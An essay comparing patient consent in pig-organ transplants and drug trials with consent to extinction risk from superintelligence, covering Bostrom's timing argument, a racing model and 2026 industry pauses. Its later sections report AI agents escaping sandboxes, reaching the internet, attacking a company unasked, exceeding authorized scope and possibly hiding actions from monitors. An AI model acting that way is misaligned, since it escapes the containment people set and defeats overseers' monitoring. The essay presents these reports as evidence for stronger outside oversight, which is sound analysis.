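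Tim Andrews was 66 and had kidney failure caused by diabetes. Hindustan Times' *Pig kidney kept man off dialysis for 9 months* reports that he had an estimated 9% chance of receiving a human kidney within five years, and a more than 40% risk of dying or losing his place on the waiting list. In January 2025 surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital gave him a kidney from a gene-edited pig. Daily Tribune's *Pig Kidney Bridge to Human Transplant Marks Medical First* (2026) reports that he went 271 days without dialysis and that, after the pig kidney failed, he received a human one, which worked at once. Few people would have called the gamble unreasonable if only his own life had been at stake.

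The danger to others comes mainly from viruses. All pigs carry porcine endogenous retroviruses, which are viral sequences built into their DNA, so clean housing doesn't remove them. CDC's *U.S. Public Health Service Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* describes laboratory work in which some of these viruses infected human cells. Human blood serum normally destroys the virus, but after passing through human cells once, the virus can resist it. Removing a patient's antibodies or engineering the pig helps the organ survive, but may also change how easily the virus infects the patient. Recipients take drugs that suppress their immune system, so a new virus would start in someone less able to fight it, and could then spread to close contacts and the wider public. Scientists at a federal workshop in 1997 concluded that nobody could yet say how likely this was.

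In January 2022 surgeons at the University of Maryland gave David Bennett, a 57-year-old man with terminal heart failure, the first gene-edited pig heart. He died two months later. His doctors found that the heart had carried a pig virus, porcine cytomegalovirus, although the supplier had screened the animal. They suspected that the virus contributed to his death but couldn't be sure. Nobody else is known to have caught it, and it was not one of the retroviruses that had worried officials most. But the case shows that screening can miss an infection, and *Ethical and legislative advances in xenotransplantation for clinical translation* cites the same virus as one that may be detected only after the transplant.

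An infection might stay hidden for years, so recipients take on duties that may outlast the organ. The CDC guideline calls for long-term or lifelong surveillance whatever happens to the transplant. A notice in the Federal Register recommends keeping certain records and specimens for 50 years, because several viruses that have caused problems in human transplants stay dormant for long periods and spread through body fluids. A standard consent form would also cover possible quarantine, education for family members and partners, and an autopsy, according to *What does it take to consent to islet cell xenotransplantation?*. People who have repeated contact with a recipient's blood or saliva should receive counselling and not donate blood.

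So far the results are encouraging for patients. Doctors found no sign that Andrews had caught anything from the pig, and the supplier, eGenesis, had inactivated the pig's retroviruses. By September 2026 five people had received the company's kidneys, and three of the organs had lasted more than eight months, according to International Business Times' *Genetically Engineered Pig Kidneys Show Success In Human Transplant Trials*. In November Molly Falco, a 58-year-old from New Hampshire, reached a full year with hers, longer than anyone else is known to have done. HealthDay's *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* (2026) reports that eGenesis will begin a formal trial with 33 patients at ten US centres in January 2027. A rival company, United Therapeutics, began a kidney trial in 2025, has since started another, and has permission for a small heart trial.

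### When the patient's agreement was not enough

On 16 October 1997 the FDA halted every US clinical trial that used pig cells, tissues or organs. To restart them, developers needed a test for infectious retrovirus in the pig material, a way to screen and monitor the recipients, and consent forms that explained the danger. Only the last condition concerned consent, so informed consent alone was not enough to restart a trial.

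The volunteers were often seriously ill, and waiting could harm them. According to the guideline that records the hold, 13 Americans a day were dying for lack of an organ, though most pig trials of the period used cells and would have saved few of them. The FDA made willing patients wait because of a danger that nobody could quantify.

The American Society of Transplant Surgeons called the draft guideline an unnecessary intrusion by government. A group of 44 virologists wanted strict regulation, and some participants at a 1998 workshop favoured a national moratorium. The government received more than 140 written comments, held public workshops and decided to allow small, supervised trials.

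Consent was required throughout. *Xenotransplantation*, an article on the bioethics of these trials, calls it a "necessary condition" but not a "sufficient condition", because the researchers must also judge whether the risks are acceptable. Bennett and Andrews received their organs through the FDA's expanded access programme. Neither man could have used Right to Try, because no pig organ had completed a phase I trial.

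People in medical studies may normally leave at any time, but a xenotransplant recipient who stops attending check-ups could infect others before doctors notice. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* describes a dispute between ethicists who want mandatory follow-up and those who defend the right to withdraw. One proposal is a Ulysses contract, in which patients agree in advance to be held to monitoring even if they later change their minds. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* notes that such contracts are especially contested when parents sign for a child. Strict rules in one country can also push patients to seek treatment in a laxer one, and *Xeno kidney* warns that these patients might bring an infection home.

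Medicine does allow some risk to outsiders. About 12 Americans die each day waiting for a kidney, or roughly 4,400 a year. Suppose pig kidneys could save them all, but could at worst start a pandemic that killed seven million people, about as many as the reported deaths from Covid. Judged only by lives saved and lost, the transplants would be worthwhile if their yearly chance of starting that pandemic was below about one in 1,600.

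The recipients' neighbours have no veto, and neither does the rest of the world. Close contacts get counselling, and a public agency decides on behalf of everyone else. The protection for outsiders is that the agency makes the decision, rather than the patient, who has little to lose, or the company, which has a product to sell.

### Who agreed to the gamble with AI

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families and countrymen for a chance at a cure, and nobody has asked the families and countrymen either. They add that the dying have options that endanger nobody else, such as ordinary medical research, AI built for narrow medical purposes, and brain preservation in the hope of later revival.

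Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI developers to a taxi driver. A drawbridge has started to rise, and the driver asks a family in the back seat whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. A successful AI would be worth far more than five minutes, but Häggström thinks the developers still act worse than the driver, because he knows the odds, risks only four lives and asks his passengers first.

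He finds one precedent for a gamble with everything. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but three of them ended their report on the question by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and the physicists turned out to be right, but they had made a decision for the whole world based on an argument they regarded as unfinished.

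Consenting to one such risk doesn't mean consenting to a series of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his limit at 2%, meaning he would not stop AI development for a lower extinction risk. Häggström warns against applying this limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Häggström admits that the medical consent rule can't simply be copied. If all eight billion people had to agree, one objector could stop any large project, and nearly all technical progress would end. Requiring fewer people to agree would leave some bearing a risk they refused, which some ethicists say is no longer informed consent. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later commentary on Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a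 solid majority of the world's population and criticizes Bostrom's paper for never mentioning consent.

The complaint is fair, because Bostrom expects company leaders or policymakers to decide how long to pause before a launch, and he asks which date would serve people best without asking who has the authority to choose it. A majority vote would be a large improvement, but if 60% of the world's population voted for a launch, the other 3.2 billion people would still face a risk they had rejected or been too young to vote on.

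### People who die while others refuse

Bostrom's argument suggests the reply that the 170,000 people who die each day didn't agree to a ban on superintelligence. If an aligned superintelligence would have saved many of them, people who block it are also deciding for others, and neither building it nor blocking it has everyone's consent.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would kill "exactly the same people". This answer holds only if disaster is close to certain. At a 20% risk, a launch would probably save most of the people who would otherwise die of old age, so the answer would give no reason to ignore their interests.

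People who die of old age during a ban have a different complaint from people killed by a badly designed AI, because nobody inflicted old age on them, whereas particular people chose to launch the AI. The patients who waited during the FDA's hold lost a chance of treatment, but their illness gave them no right to expose the public to a virus. Most people would think that a dying billionaire likewise had no right to launch a superintelligence in time to be cured.

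This difference has limits. A government that withheld a safe and proven cure would wrong the people who died without it, even though it had not made them ill. As the risk of a launch falls, refusing to launch looks more like withholding that cure. A 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths among people now alive, about as many as die every seven weeks. A 20% chance means 1.6 billion, or about 26 years of deaths at the present rate. The reply is therefore strong against people who would accept no risk, but much weaker against people who want the risk reduced first.

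A refusal can usually be undone, since people who vote against a launch this year can vote for it next year, whereas a launch that kills everyone can't be. But people who die in between don't get a second vote. Bostrom raises a version of this worry in a footnote. If the people with influence over a launch are always neither very old nor very sick, it will always suit them to wait, and by the time they are old, others will have replaced them. A fair procedure would have to give people with little time left a real hearing, which a simple majority vote might not do.

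### Footnote 21

Bostrom's simplest model uses the chance that a launch kills everyone, but he says in footnote 21 that one could more generally use the expected fraction of the population that dies. A forum commenter pointed out that if only this fraction matters, a 97% chance of killing everybody is no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years.

| | A 97% risk that everyone shares | A certain death for 97% of people |
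|---|---|---|
| Average years left for people now alive | 42 | 42 |
| Expected deaths at launch | 7.76 billion | 7.76 billion |
| People certain to survive | none | 240 million |
| Chance that humanity ends | 97% | none |

The model favours both deals because each comes out slightly better than the 40 years people can expect without superintelligence. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous. But the commenter argued that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing should think the first deal is worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive. It would therefore be odd to reject the second deal and accept the first.

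Bostrom again responds that the model shows only which launches raise life expectancy, and his later models add risk aversion and impatience. But each person faces the same odds whether a launch risks killing everyone or is certain to kill the same share of people, chosen at random, so the models still rate the two equally with these additions. In the timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and research removes a twentieth of it each year, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk is about 32%. By the same reasoning, that launch is as good as killing 2.6 billion people at random for the benefit of the rest.

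He also suggested that going out and killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even when the number of deaths is the same. Many people would agree, but this distinction undermines his life-expectancy calculation. If it matters who causes a death, a death from a launch should count for more than a death from old age, and the calculation counts them equally. A company that launches a system it believes has a 20% chance of killing everyone is also doing more than allowing technology to progress.

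His last point, that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, is slightly stronger. If everyone shares one fate, no lucky minority inherits the property of the dead, and nobody is left to grieve. But there is a 97% chance that the equal outcome is everyone's death.

The objection shows that a rise in average life expectancy can't justify a gamble by itself. That matters for Bostrom's conclusions, because he also reasons from the fraction of people who would die. Since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, he writes, the highest tolerable chance of building one could be "plausibly as high as 100%" under his assumptions. The objection doesn't show that every risk is wrong, though. Part of the horror comes from imagining somebody carrying out the killings, and societies accept projects, such as new motorways, that will predictably kill a few people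 nobody can name in advance.

### What is left after ordinary deaths

When a phase I patient dies, other people survive. The patient's children grow up, colleagues may finish the patient's work, and the trial's results may help someone else. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes two things that could make human extinction bad. Going Extinct is the suffering and early deaths of the people alive at the time, and Being Extinct is the lasting absence of humanity afterwards.

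*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) uses the term "equivalence views" for views on which only the process of dying out (Going Extinct) can be bad. On these views, if everyone freely chose not to have children, humanity could end without anything bad happening. On further-loss views, the resulting absence of humanity (Being Extinct) is a further harm. Derek Parfit, the best-known defender of this idea, thought the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying was far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. Others point to the loss of unfinished projects that take many generations, such as a complete scientific account of the universe.

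A person-affecting view counts some of these losses directly, and others only because living people care about them.

| What ordinary deaths leave intact | How a view that counts only existing people can include it |
|---|---|
| Other people now alive | Directly, as years of their own lives |
| Children already born | Directly, and through their parents' concern for them |
| Shared projects, such as a science or a language | Only if living people want them to continue |
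| People not yet conceived | Only through living people's wishes about them |

Bostrom's formulas leave these wishes out, as Jan Kulveit objected. In another footnote, Bostrom mentions an old person who would prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and people who care about generations that may never exist. He offers these examples only to explain why people's stated preferences may differ from their narrow interest. A dying woman who hopes her language will outlive her would lose something if humanity went extinct that she wouldn't lose by dying in hospital.

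Counting only existing people doesn't commit anyone to adding up life-years either. Torres cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who applies contractualism, the moral theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that a principle permitting extinction would be acceptable if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people now alive. Extinction caused by AI would have such effects. A healthy 20-year-old seems to have good grounds to reject a principle that lets a company risk their life without asking. An 80-year-old might have similar grounds to reject a permanent ban, and contractualists would have to compare the two complaints. Consent is therefore a central issue even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

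Torres holds an equivalence view and doubts that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone. The paper's argument that extinction would be terrible therefore doesn't rely on the interests of future people or on a high estimate of the risk.

### A patient who opposes his own cure

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, is a real person in nearly the same position as Bostrom's patient. At 57 he had a stroke, which he describes in *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me* as the greatest horror he had experienced. The cause was a cavernoma, a cluster of fragile blood vessels, so deep in his brain that surgery would be extremely risky. He lives with constant pain and has a few percent chance of another stroke each year. His worst fear is a stroke that leaves him conscious, in pain and unable to move or speak.

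He could choose regular monitoring alone, or radiation treatment that might lower the risk over several years but might fail. His doctors disagreed. He leaned towards monitoring, largely because he thought AI might kill everyone, in which case a risky treatment now would be wasted, or might transform medicine, in which case much safer treatments could exist within a few years.

Miller also believes that building AI much smarter than people, without first learning to align it with human values, would probably cause extinction or something worse. He describes himself as "opposing AI progress while needing it" for his recovery. His position is consistent because a person can plan around an event he would prevent if he could, just as someone who votes against a new airport may still buy a house near it.

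Miller's essay separates private interest from public judgement, which the surgery analogy combines. His illness gives him a private interest in early AI, and the surgery argument depends on such interests. His public judgement, about what anyone should be allowed to build, takes account of the odds and everybody else's lives. Bostrom says that sick people should generally want an earlier launch than healthy people do, "other things equal", and Miller's case shows how much that condition leaves out. His opposition may not be entirely selfless, since he thinks he would probably die too, and he fears outcomes worse than death. But under the undiscounted model, a man with his beliefs should accept nearly any risk short of certain extinction, and he doesn't.

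One essay can't show what most seriously ill people think, but it does show that we can't assume a patient would agree to endanger everyone just because he stands to benefit from a cure. A company that cited the suffering of people like Miller as a reason to hurry would be speaking for at least one person who disagrees.

### The survey that nobody seems to have done

No published survey appears to have asked the public what risk of human extinction they would accept in return for much longer lives. Häggström guesses that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a 1,000-year life, and would think the question mad, but he says he is relying on his own experience of other people. One reader of his commentary replied that he would certainly accept 1% and would think seriously about 20%, and that somebody ought to run a study. Bostrom's claim that few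 people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once is also a guess, although research in health economics supports his broader point that people are averse to such risks.

The existing medical surveys don't show what risks people would accept on behalf of humanity. Agrawal and colleagues never asked their volunteers, who would accept a 10% risk of death for themselves, whether they would accept it for their children. People who are ill also accept far more risk than healthy people who imagine being ill, and most people are healthy.

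A useful survey would offer the same odds and the same extra years in three versions, with the risk falling on only the person answering, on a random tenth of the population, or on everyone, who would live or die together. If acceptance fell sharply between versions, that would suggest people object to endangering others or to ending humanity, and not just to the chance of dying. It would also help to specify who makes the decision, since people might accept a risk from an elected government that they would refuse from a company. The results would not settle what is right, and people might answer carelessly about events so far outside their experience. But the surgery argument is about what is good for eight billion people, and its defenders and critics are both currently guessing what those people would choose.

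## Prior evidence, stopping rules and competition

Anyone answering such a survey would first want to know how likely the disaster is, and researchers disagree enormously about this. A phase I volunteer can at least get rough odds from a doctor. The doctor must also stop raising the dose when it proves too toxic, and other patients can't make the drug more dangerous by signing up.

### Counted deaths and estimated ones

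A new drug may be worse than its predecessors, but the doctor starts with records of thousands of earlier patients and can revise the estimate of the drug's effects as patients at each dose do well or badly.

Estimates of the extinction risk from AI are judgements. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave his own figure on BBC radio in December 2024, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave his at an Axios event in September 2025.

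| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, median | 3% | The same |
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey, median | 5% | Extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of power |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | Extinction within about 30 years |
| Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
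| Yudkowsky and Soares | Close to certain | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence soon |

The highest estimate in this table is about 250 times the lowest, compared with a fourfold range in published estimates of the death rate in phase I trials. Part of the gap arises because the estimates in the table answer different questions. The superforecasters also had to judge whether AI would become powerful enough by 2100 to kill everyone, and Amodei's phrase covers disasters that leave most people alive. None of these estimates is exactly the input to Bostrom's formula, which is the chance that launching a superintelligence on a particular day would kill everyone.

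These estimates are also getting old, since all of them were made before roughly the summer of 2026. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since then, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

Bostrom tries seven starting risks from 1% to 99% rather than choosing one estimate. In the model with safety tests, he treats all seven as equally likely, which makes the average 50%. That is a fair way to represent not knowing, but a surgeon who quoted a 50% risk of death on that basis would not be telling the patient anything about the operation's actual danger. The starting estimate also greatly affects the decision. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year and people die at the real rate, Bostrom's rule for waiting implies that someone who puts the present risk at 5% should launch now, while someone who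 puts it at 50% should wait about 20 years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks it is a mistake to picture AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risks depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. "With the right choices," he writes, "we can make them very small." This is a fair point, since a surgeon's skill also changes the odds. But it makes the odds harder to state, because they depend on how several companies will behave under pressure, and a developer who gives a low figure is partly vouching for his own conduct.

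Developers have something like a dose-escalation record, since each generation of models is more capable than the last and they can watch for harm along the way. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei treats this much as a trial doctor would treat a severe side effect at a moderate dose. He argues that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage, and he worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

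The analogy fails at low doses because a weak dose of a drug is still the same drug, whereas Amodei says the models of 2023 weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying them to learn how to control later ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A decade of harmless models was therefore poor evidence about the models of 2026, and those may be poor evidence about a superintelligence.

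### Treatments that people have not yet tried

Patients in phase I trials have usually run out of standard treatments, and doctors at the Toronto clinic told 84 of the people referred to them to try something else first.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity is in the position of those 84. They argue that gene therapy and cancer vaccines are still at an early stage, and that AI built for narrow medical purposes could speed up the research without leading to superintelligence. They say that "now or never" is a false choice, and they would consider it a great tragedy if nobody ever built minds smarter than ours. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring about AI as quickly as possible before he concluded that making it safe would take separate work.

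They recommend brain preservation for people who will die before medicine catches up. They argue that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore someone from a properly preserved brain, so anyone who expects AI to offer immortality should expect it to be able to do this too. The weak point is that nobody can check whether today's methods preserve brains properly until someone attempts a revival. If preservation had a one-in-ten chance of working, it would reduce the expected loss of life from waiting by about a tenth, and only among the few people who had signed up.

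One reply is that ordinary medicine is too slow for people now alive. Even daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug and one of the successes of 2026, adds months of life and is far from a cure for ageing. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would do much better soon, because new medicines must pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He also expects specialized AI to create its own dangers, such as making biological weapons easier to produce.

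But slow trials would delay a superintelligence's medicines too. Scientists designed the first Covid vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome, but even in an emergency, no regulator authorized one after full trials until December 2020, about 11 months later. Trials of cures for ageing would probably take much longer, because doctors would have to watch for harms that take years to appear. A superintelligence might learn to predict a drug's effects so reliably that trials became unnecessary, or patients might take the drugs early where the law allowed it, as Montana's now does, but we can't safely assume either.

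The patients who make the surgery argument most sympathetic may gain the least from hurrying to launch a superintelligence. Someone with ten months to live, like the typical patient in the Asian phase I studies, would probably die before a cure arrived even if the launch took place tomorrow and went well. People with perhaps five to 20 years left have the most to gain from hurrying, because they might live to see a superintelligence's cures but not those of ordinary medicine. Younger people have time to try the alternatives first.

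In his September essay, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In the same essay he calls for a slower pace, so he evidently doesn't think slowing down means giving up the cures.

### Who stops a training run

In a phase I trial, the doctors decide before the first dose which side effects will stop them from raising the dose. AI developers paused several times in 2026, and each time the company chose when to stop and when to start again.

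| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: part of its frontier training | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic: the main training run of its next model | At least six weeks |

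*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) gives the dates. In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) then reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

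During its 11-day pause in frontier model training, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to work on breaking out of its own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists.

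This work was useful and resembles a phase I trial, since it uncovered a harm before anyone raised the dose. The difference is that OpenAI itself decided that its repairs were good enough. It resumed training on 1 October and told the public on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

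The FDA's 1997 halt to the pig-cell trials applied to every developer, and the agency set the conditions for restarting, whereas OpenAI's pause applied only to OpenAI.

Anthropic's delay comes closer to a precaution. The company postponed pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted this; the company wanted better security and alignment than it had. He has warned that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller internal research continues during the pause, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety and security work.

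Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei calls measures like these experiments, not permanent commitments. He proposes a law that would require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, and let regulators block a model whose capabilities pass certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. He leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests no values. Until someone sets them, the proposal amounts to a promise to exercise judgement, whereas the doctors in a 3 + 3 trial know that two bad reactions at the same dose will stop them.

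The pauses were also short by the standards of Bostrom's argument. Even at the fastest rate of safety progress he assumes, which he expects only once AGI exists, an 11-day pause would lower a 50% risk of extinction to about 48%, and a six-week pause to about 44%. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Still, the companies gave up something they valued by pausing. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI described its September pause as having a competitive cost.

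### How a race raises the risk

A patient who joins a phase I trial doesn't make the drug more toxic for the others and, if anything, leaves later patients better informed. Companies racing to build superintelligence, however, can raise the risk for one another and for everyone else.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how this could happen. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

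Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that there are *n* teams, that none of them knows how capable anyone is (itself included), and that all have chosen the same level of safety. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises that chance by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the AI has to work before it matters whose it is. The team therefore gains ε × *s* × *e*/µ. Against this, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams go on cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

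*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*).

If this comes to 1 or more, they take every precaution.

When two bitter rivals compete, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. A single team would have no rival and, in this model, would build the AI safely. The technology is the same in all three cases, and no team wants a disaster.

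These risks can be compared with the acceptable-risk threshold, which was about 61% for an average person who is impatient, mildly risk-averse and hopeful of a better life after the launch. That person should accept a launch by two rivals and refuse one by five. But even the two-team launch is a poor choice, because the same benefit is available at a lower risk. If the two teams minded losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), they would take every precaution and the risk would be zero. Similarly, a heart patient who learned that an operation was dangerous mainly because two surgeons were racing to finish first would ask them to stop racing rather than consider whether a 50% risk was acceptable.

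Doctors publish trial results to make later patients safer, but in the model, more information can make disaster more likely. If the two bitter rivals learn how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

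Their model is crude. It has one winner and one decision, full precautions remove all danger, and the teams can't make agreements or inspect one another. Real companies can do both, at least in principle. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September. Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, because otherwise nobody could verify that a company was keeping its promise to slow down. OpenAI wants common standards so that companies taking longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

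Bostrom helped to write the racing model, but he leaves the race out of his timing model. He assumes a single decision-maker who can pick a launch date and pause when AGI arrives. He admits that he has treated timing "as if there were a simple knob to turn" and that nobody has full control. Among kinds of pause, he prefers one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions until a competitor catches up. He says it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months.

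Competition considerably weakens Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his example with a 50% starting risk, a pause of 1.3 years lowered the risk to about 26%, but a developer with a three-month lead could lower it only to about 37% before a rival caught up. A company can easily hurry on its own, but how long it can pause depends on its competitors. For two countries with nearly equal progress, Bostrom suggests suspending large training runs for a fixed period and letting inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

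### Illness or rivalry as the motive

Some people who run AI companies talk about disease and death. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that would not have been treatable 50 years ago. He started out as a biologist, partly because of illness in his family, and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end disease within about a decade.

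These statements explain why someone would want to build AI. They don't show that mortality is the reason for the racing. Amodei writes that he feels "the urgency personally", and then, in the same essay, that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His father's death is about as strong a private reason for haste as anyone could have, and he doesn't think it settles the question. (A man with a treatable cancer behind him may also have more years to wait than his father did.)

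The racing model helps separate a developer's wish to save lives from its wish to win. A developer who cared only about saving the sick would not mind which company found the cure, since the patients would live either way. In the model, this is the case of zero enmity, in which every team takes full precautions. Concern about mortality can make a company want AI sooner and accept more risk than a healthier population would. It can't explain why the company would want to build AI before its rivals, unless the company expects their AI to be dangerous or to serve bad ends.

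Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build it before anyone else, and the second is AI's great benefits. In the model, his fear of those states counts as high enmity. The fear may well be justified, but in the model teams cut just as many corners when their enmity is justified as when it is petty.

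He denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good safety practices because recruits and customers reward them. But he concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

The costs that companies mention when they pause may also show what they are weighing. If delaying superintelligence by six weeks delayed an end to all death by six weeks, about seven million more people would die. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged competitive costs. Money matters too. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before it announced its delay, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion.

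Competition therefore seems the better explanation for the speed, though mortality may be a sincere reason for being in the field. Russell's view that each chief executive would like to disarm but can't do so alone fits the events of autumn 2026, when the companies endorsed a slower pace together and then made short pauses separately. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some people privately admit to risking everyone's lives for their own immortality, but they name nobody, and this is weak evidence about the people in charge.

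### Who gets to state the odds

Drug companies also gain when a trial goes ahead, and investigators can advance their careers, so medicine doesn't rely on them to be neutral. An ethics board reads the protocol before anyone takes the drug and can refuse to approve it, the FDA can put the trial on hold, and outside researchers can later count the deaths. Patients may still misjudge their chances, but anyone can check the true rates.

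AI developers know more than anyone else about how their systems behave, and they stand to gain the most from a low estimate of the danger. Outsiders often learn of a problem only when a company discloses it. OpenAI's review of its agents' activity since July has led it to inform more than 100 organizations of unauthorized actions. People who give very high estimates aren't neutral either, since some have built their reputations on the warning, but they can't launch the systems.

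Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which is a real improvement on relying on a company's own word. Amodei says these outsiders check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how well the models are aligned, but he doesn't list refusing permission among their duties. He also says that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed testers would examine each frontier model, and regulators could block its training, release or internal use.

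Such a regulator would have no record of past launches to consult, and its estimate of extinction risk might be no better than anyone else's. It could still require specific tests before a company went further, as the FDA did when it made developers find a way to test for pig viruses.
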